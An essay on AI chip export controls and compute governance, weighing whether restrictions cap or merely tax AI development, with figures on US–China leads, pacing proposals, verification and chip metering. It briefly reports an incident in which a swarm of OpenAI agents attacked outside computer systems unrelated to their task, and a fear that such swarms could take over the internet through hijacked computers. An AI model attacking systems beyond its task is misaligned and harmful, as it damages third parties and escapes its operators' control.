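Denying others a capability is even harder because trained models can be copied. If a developer pays to train a model and publishes its parameters, as DeepSeek and Moonshot usually do, others avoid the cost of training. According to the Institute for Progress's 2026 report on automated AI research, well-resourced governments can also steal parameters, and AI companies currently can't prevent it. Once someone has the parameters, a chip restriction would affect only how many copies they could run.

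The Institute for Progress expects denial to be temporary in any case. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the US government to restrict its deployment. In August the institute estimated that Chinese organizations would widely have the means to deploy a model that capable by the end of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a low hacking score, which suggests that hacking ability could take longer. Either way, the restriction gives defenders months to repair software, and it works only against dangers they can deal with in that time.

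### Time for safety work

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies keep training models but slow the rate of improvement so that safety work can keep up. Amodei was reacting to the speedup in research and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

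The essay proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then attempting global coordination. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to show the problems that researchers need to study.

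According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei's essay says that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If the leader has an eight-month lead and progresses at half speed, a follower at full speed catches up after 16 months. In that time the leader has done eight months' worth of work, so slowing down has gained it eight months. The gain is the same at any other reduced speed, though it may be larger if the follower relies on copying the leader and therefore slows down too.

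Even if chip restrictions only raise costs, they help by lengthening the US lead over China. The Institute for Progress says that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that this gives it a lead of about eight months. It thinks tighter controls could raise the ratio well above 100, adding several months, and cites an industry estimate that preventing distillation could add another seven. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years. That is optimistic but not unreasonable, since the total would be 23 months if a second tenfold advantage added another eight.

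| Time gained or wanted | Length |
|---|---|
| Delay from higher Chinese chip costs in 2025, if methods spread freely | About 2.5 months |
| American lead, according to the Institute for Progress | About 8 months |
| The same lead after the best possible policies | Over 2 years |
| Extra time Amodei hopes for | 1–2 years |

The cost increase alone provides only a fraction of the time Amodei wants, and it has to keep pace with evasion. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing compute, but that approved sales, smuggling, foreign chip factories and rental reduce its advantage in access to about tenfold. In Rhodium Group's scenario where rental continues and Chinese chipmaking grows fast, that advantage falls from sevenfold in 2027 to threefold in 2030. The leader would then lose about nine months of its lead if the follower copied nothing,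 and about four months if it copied everything.

A longer lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a start, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. It is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

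Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 12 weeks, and the company can do other research during them. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. So far the leading companies have used most of their lead over China to stay ahead of each other, and a longer lead wouldn't change that by itself.

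Others doubt that any realistic lead would be enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, no chip restriction can provide enough time, and an agreement with China becomes necessary.

### Must China slow down too?

Many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China's is slowed too. Amodei gives two reasons. Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies had been careful to avoid, and even if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily. An essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) puts China several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and Amodei thinks those years are very likely the decisive ones, which would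 make temporary controls sufficient.

The US could slow AI development somewhat even if China keeps going at full speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but is only about 1.9 times as fast because research is hard to split across more machines. The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. This weakens the claim that China must slow down first, but chip controls still matter, for a different reason, because they help maintain the compute gap. Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal models or copy methods.

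Opponents argue that restrictions intensify the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American controls partly to compute governance, and says they became part of a contest in which whoever builds human-level AI supposedly wins. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out, and cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent.

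Beijing's reaction to the first pacing essay supports some of this. Its foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Leicht and Singer expect that position to soften if Chinese companies find catastrophic risks in their own models. Controls haven't ended all cooperation. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this modest step doesn't show that China would accept limits on its developers while the United States was restricting their chips.

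Controls might also help the United States get an agreement with China. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI and offer to refrain in return for mutual pacing. The threat is weak if controls only raise costs, because China would concede little to avoid costs it can afford. Beijing has already held back imports of H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell. Access to rented compute or chipmaking equipment may be worth more to China than those chips.

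A control that only raises costs can antagonize Beijing without improving safety much. Beijing objects to the attempt to hold China back whether or not it succeeds, while the safety benefit depends on how much delay the control causes. Stricter controls cause more delay but may also cause more alarm, and nobody has measured how the two compare.

Lifland would reverse the usual order by having the United States pause its own AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would resume only if the talks failed, moving as slowly as it could without losing the race, and would try to slow China down. Pausing first puts part of the American lead at risk. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep export controls in place during any talks.

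### Restrictions on American developers

Smuggling is less of a problem for a government that wants to slow its own developers, because those companies buy their chips openly, run them in large data centers and answer to domestic courts. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce domestic rules today. But legislators would still have to choose between raising the price of compute and limiting its quantity.

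A levy on large training runs would hardly affect the richest companies. A run as large as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would cost roughly $700 million at $2 per H100-hour. A 100 percent levy would add another $700 million, or about four days of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate. A levy on all compute would have a larger effect. If it doubled the price and budgets stayed fixed, every company could buy half as much compute. With frontier compute tripling each year, that would cause a one-time delay of about eight months at the American frontier. The delay would erase roughly the whole American lead over China, unless China paid a similar levy.

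A fixed license fee would have even less effect on large runs, because it doesn't rise with their size. It would mainly keep small companies out. Developers can't pay to shorten a waiting period like Amodei's, although they can keep using their previous models in the meantime.

Limits on data centers restrict how much compute developers have, but not how they use it. A company could respond by serving fewer customers and keeping the compute it uses for research. The Institute for Progress opposes a proposed ban on new data centers because it would also prevent useful applications of AI. Such a ban could still attract support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

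Parrack suggests capping the compute that companies use for research but not for deployment. This would limit the activity that worries supporters of pacing, but someone would have to distinguish research from deployment, which is hard because much of modern training looks like serving customers. Evaluators inside the company could check what the machines were doing, so such a cap is more practical at home than abroad.

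Even a good domestic cap could push work elsewhere. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, discusses the government's recent export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. He thinks strict controls encourage foreign substitutes and loose ones leak, and concludes that the better answer has always been to run faster. This may be sound advice for staying ahead, but it leaves no time for the safety work that pacing is supposed to allow.

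### What would turn a tax into a cap

Governments would need control over chip production, an accurate count of existing chips, and a way to verify how their owners use them.

When production is restricted, buyers can't get more chips by paying more. The Institute for Progress supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allied governments to stop selling China the older lithography machines its chipmakers still depend on. This could slow the growth of Chinese output, but it couldn't enforce a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ operations, because Huawei's chips from 2026 alone could in theory perform that many in less than an hour. To hold Chinese developers to that ceiling, inspectors would have to monitor Chinese-made chips too, which they could do only with Beijing's consent.

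Existing chips are a problem even if production stops. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold from 2022 through 2025. If inspectors missed one in a thousand, someone who gathered those 20,000 chips in one place could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the number of hidden chips, even if they are a tiny share of the total. They propose that intelligence agencies and police search for these chips using sales records, power consumption and surprise inspections, because neither country would believe the other's declaration.

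A higher ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would be easier to enforce, because the same 20,000 chips would need four years to reach it. But it would allow training runs twice as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and better algorithms would make runs of that size more capable every year.

Verification is the least developed part. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones most important for a treaty are the least mature. They include mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model and on-chip meters that count operations. The meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated, so governments could require meters on a smaller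 share of the world's chips. Until the hardware exists, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, but they acknowledge that the political will for an agreement on those terms does not yet exist.

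## Safety goals that a higher price can still serve

Some safety goals don't require stopping the richest developers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues described several in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on which much later work on compute governance builds. They argued that governments can use chips to see who is building advanced AI (visibility), steer compute toward some users and away from others (allocation), and make developers follow rules (enforcement). Ansari traces the approach to properties of compute that let governments detect it (large training runs need big buildings and a lot of power), withhold it by controlling chip sales, and measure it by counting operations. If developers can pay their way around a restriction, governments lose much of their power to withhold compute, but they may still be able to detect and measure it.

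### Keeping out developers with small budgets

At $2 per H100-hour, the example training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations costs about $33 million. In Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, arithmetic costs 3.4 times as much on Huawei's, which would raise the bill to about $113 million. Alibaba or Moonshot could pay that, but a start-up with $33 million could not.

The start-up has to wait until the cost comes down. If the cost of a given capability falls f-fold a year, a cost multiplier m delays a developer with a constant budget by

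delay in years = ln m ÷ ln f

With m = 3.4 and f = 13, the delay is about six months. The 13-fold figure, from Roodman and Bye, is for the cost of running models, so six months is the delay for someone who wants to use an existing capability. Training costs fall more slowly, so the delay is longer for someone who wants to build a model.

| Yearly fall in cost | What gets cheaper | Delay if m = 2 | Delay if m = 3.4 | Delay if m = 5 |
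|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Running a model to reach a given score | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 4-fold | Reaching a given capability (CNAS) | 6 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 3-fold | Training, from better algorithms | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 2.1-fold | Training, by the lower estimate | 11 months | 20 months | 26 months |

The threefold rate is probably the best guide for a developer that must keep using old chips, since it excludes gains from cheaper hardware. Such a developer would wait about 13 months, or about 8 months if its budget also doubled every year.

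The multiplier adds the same delay whatever the budget. A group with only $1 million would have to wait 3.2 years for the example run without the restriction and 4.3 years with it. Most of that wait comes from the ordinary price of compute.

That price also keeps rising at the frontier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million on GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. It also cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 3.4 raises the price of entry as much as 17 months of normal growth would. A small developer that wants to stay at the frontier may never catch up, while one that wants a fixed capability gets it about a year late.

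If higher chip prices reduce the number of developers, a regulator has fewer organizations to supervise. But US export controls raise prices based on a developer's country, not its budget or intentions, so a careful start-up in Shanghai pays more for chips than a careless one in a country without restrictions.

Open-weight releases can end the exclusion immediately, because nobody else then has to pay for the training. Grogan notes that the leading open reasoning models of early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions and were free to anyone. Open-weight models are three to eight months behind closed ones, depending on the measure, so a frontier capability tends to become free to download before a 13-month delay is over.

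Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, but not many. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which fits in the memory of nine H100s. Renting nine H100s costs $18 an hour at the usual $2 each, or $61 if restrictions multiply the price by 3.4. Neither price would deter a small criminal group. A restriction that fails to stop the richest Chinese developers from building a model therefore can't keep small groups from having it too, unless those developers stop publishing their models.

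### Seeing who uses large amounts of compute

Large amounts of compute are hard to buy discreetly. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports, citing the International Energy Agency, that capital spending by five technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025. The agency expects it to rise another 75 percent in 2026, which would bring it to about $700 billion. A regulator trying to locate most of the world's AI chips can therefore start with a handful of companies.

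A price increase doesn't interfere with reporting requirements as long as the purchases remain legal, since they apply equally to a company that paid double for its chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required reports on very large training runs and on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that governments can administer such a requirement, though nobody tested it against companies determined to hide something.

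Better algorithms make these thresholds less effective, because developers can train equally capable models with less compute. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took just under the European threshold, and pre-training the equally capable V4.1-Flash took less than half of it. Higher chip prices could make this problem slightly worse, because a developer that pays more per operation has more reason to use fewer operations. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ operations to keep up with the growth of frontier training. That would reduce paperwork, but the law would then no longer presume systemic risk in a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

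Regulators also depend on developers to report how much compute they use. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check those figures.

Cloud companies could supply some of that evidence. For billing, they already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work takes. Ansari rates these records as usable now and thorough identity checks as feasible in the near term. For those checks, a cloud company would ask who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the compute for. Under one proposal, the company would also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

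Software can recognize AI training from patterns in power and network use. In one set of tests, it was right 95 percent of the time across ten types of model. At that rate, a company classifying 10,000 jobs would get about 500 wrong. Researchers also haven't systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

Customers can also split their work. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, in which several members pointed out that if a developer can divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare payments, identities and timing across many accounts, most of which belong to start-ups, academics and ordinary businesses. Other members replied that frontier clusters are so much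 larger than normal ones that even a lower threshold would affect few people. A tenth of a 20,000-chip cluster is 2,000 chips, far more than most university researchers use, so the reply seems right for training, but it works less well for harmful uses that need only a few chips.

### Limiting how many agents can run

Two developers with equally good models can differ greatly in how many copies they can run. The model from the example training run needs about 400 billion operations per token. If an H100 generates text at a tenth of its peak speed, it produces 250 tokens per second, enough for five AI agents at 50 tokens per second each. A developer with 100,000 H100s can therefore run half a million agents. If each chip cost 3.4 times as much, the same budget would support about 150,000.

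Higher chip prices help with dangers that grow with the number of copies of a model running, such as attacks on thousands of computer networks at once, mass surveillance, or a large automated workforce that speeds up AI research. They do little about a model that can explain to one person how to make a biological weapon.

Even for dangers that depend on scale, a higher price can reduce the danger by less than it reduces the number of agents. Parrack's estimates imply that 3.5 times as much compute makes AI research only about 1.9 times as fast. If that relation also holds for automated researchers, cutting their number by a factor of 3.4 would roughly halve the speed of research.

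A more basic weakness is that a higher price removes the least valuable uses first. A company facing expensive chips will drop its free chatbot before the agents that improve its next model, and a government will pay very high prices for agents that break into a rival's military networks. The shortage may therefore mostly affect consumer products and barely affect the uses that matter most for safety. Amodei fears that AI agents could spread to hijacked computers, where they would run without paying for chips.

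The restriction's effect on the absolute number of agents is also short-lived. If running costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a developer whose costs are 3.4 times higher because of the restriction can run as many agents of a given quality after six months as it could have run at the start without it. But an unrestricted rival with the same budget can still run 3.4 times as many for as long as the price difference lasts. A restriction on deployment is therefore better at preserving an advantage over a rival than at keeping the total number of agents low.

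### Attaching conditions to access

A government can also sell access on conditions, such as screening of users, a ban on resale or reports on where the chips are. Buyers have a reason to accept these conditions if the alternatives cost more, so a restriction that works like a tax by raising black-market prices can steer them toward chips that someone can monitor. For example, a Chinese company that paid double the American price for monitored access to a B300 server would still pay about two-thirds less than the highest black-market price of November 2026.

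One reseller's reaction illustrates the incentive. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive whose company supplies customers in Malaysia. He complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, but said the company would gladly install Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped its customers get approval.

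Conditions on chip sales are hard to enforce after delivery, though. Tang and Tran think American officials will struggle to check compliance with the conditions on H200 sales inside China, where owners can move chips after import and shell companies can hide who uses them. Features built into the chips could help.

**Location checks** are closest to being ready. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shanghai, more than 3,700 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, couldn't appear to be in Malaysia unless someone had copied its secret key to a device there.

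Early versions can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran, which is enough to tell most countries apart but not to settle cases near a border. They see the method as a way for officials to decide which chips to investigate, such as those that turn up in the wrong country or stop replying. A smuggler can still disconnect a chip from the internet and train a model on it, and Nvidia says its software can't switch a chip off remotely.

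On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, less than 2 percent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress.

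The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, but Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies makes Foster's account more believable.

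The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, so the department could require inspections but never location signals. That version also describes the inspections as "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal training, compares them with nuclear inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrive. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would cover chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It apparently would not cover chips that stay with their present owners abroad.

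In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the measures needed and that congressional leaders could release the text within days. Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text. The Commerce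 Department would then have to require security mechanisms by about the end of 2027.

**Metering**, in which a chip counts its own operations, would reveal much more than its location. Ansari compares three designs:

- Designers could scatter about 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works and would block further computation when it ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but they would lie exposed all over its surface.
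- They could put a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure to watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- They could adapt the counters that an H100 already has for finding faults. This is the cheapest design and the easiest to cheat, because owners can reach the counters through the chip's own software.

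Ansari suggests using the existing counters for cooperative domestic companies and developing the enclosed processor for rivals. No chip yet has a working meter of the more secure kinds, and estimates of development time put widespread use in the 2030s. A meter also can't restrain buyers of Huawei's chips unless China agrees to build it in.

### When restrictions push compute out of sight

The main objection to pursuing these goals through restrictions is that they can drive developers to hardware outsiders can't monitor. Tang and Tran argue that closing one source of compute moves demand to others. If renting becomes harder, developers may buy more chips from smugglers. Tighter identity checks also make foreign governments worry about espionage, which gives them another reason to want their own chips. Each new condition can therefore shorten how long American companies have any influence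 over Chinese AI.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies before November 2026. The operators of the data centers housing those chips could have seen who was using them. If the remote access rule moves that work to smuggled and Chinese chips, foreign regulators will lose the chance to monitor it, though the US government had apparently not been getting figures on these rentals anyway.

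How much work moves depends on how many other chips developers can get. If smugglers and Chinese factories could quickly replace the rented chips, developers would keep their compute, but outsiders would no longer be able to see it. A restriction that only raises costs is therefore the worst case for visibility. Huawei had already sold all it could make in 2026, so part of the rented compute would have no replacement for a year or more. Only some of the work would move at first, and more would move as Chinese production expands.

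Outsiders could still observe some Chinese AI development. Satellite images show the size of large Chinese data centers, though not what they are used for, and CAISI can test any model whose weights are public. Work that returns to China also becomes easier for the Chinese government to inspect. This wouldn't help American officials monitor a rival, but it could help prevent accidents if Beijing chose to supervise its developers closely.

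BIS could license access to chips through monitored clouds, approving large rentals on condition that the operator verifies its customers, keeps the chips at an approved site and reports unusually large jobs. The working group described by Tang and Tran discussed a tiered version, with strict checks on the newest chips and easier access to older ones. Its members thought this "quite doable" for data centers abroad, because the government can attach conditions to chip exports. The legal basis is less clear for data centers in the United States. Tan similarly suggests examining license applications only for clusters big enough to train frontier models, a far higher threshold than the roughly 760 H100s in the November rule.

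Chinese developers might refuse, fearing that Washington would study their methods. Tan notes that cloud companies have the technical ability to monitor what customers run, but generally say they don't. Developers might more readily accept operators in third countries who reported only customers' identities and total use, though those reports would reveal less. Beijing might also obstruct the arrangement, as it did with the H200.

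Licensed renting still looks like the best available compromise for visibility. Loss of visibility is a strong objection to a near-total ban on foreign rentals, because outsiders could have monitored rented chips more easily than any other part of China's supply. It is a weaker objection to limits on selling chips into China, where American officials could see little after delivery anyway.

### Which goals survive a tax

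The durations below are rough estimates based on training costs falling threefold a year and running costs falling 13-fold a year. The cost multiplier is 3.4 unless the table gives another.

| Goal | Does it survive a tax? | On what condition | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training runs | No | Would need limits on chip production and verified use | About 11 months for a developer whose costs rise fivefold and whose budget doubles yearly |
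| Denying a capability to everyone | No | Every developer able to build it would have to refrain | Until one developer builds it |
| Lead time for safety work | Partly | The leader spends the time on safety | About 2.5 months at 2025 Chinese chip costs, if methods spread freely |
| Excluding less-funded developers | Partly | Nobody publishes an equally capable model | About 13 months, or 3 to 8 if open-weight developers keep their present pace |
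| Visibility | Yes | Developers stay with suppliers that report | As long as monitored compute is the better deal and regulators update the thresholds |
| Limiting the number of agents | Partly | The danger depends on scale and the user has a limited budget | About 6 months in absolute numbers; relative to rivals, as long as the price gap lasts |
| Conditions on access, checked on the chip | Yes | Buyers prefer monitored chips to smuggled or Chinese ones | As long as that preference lasts; location checks could be mandatory by late 2027, but secure metering is unlikely before the 2030s |
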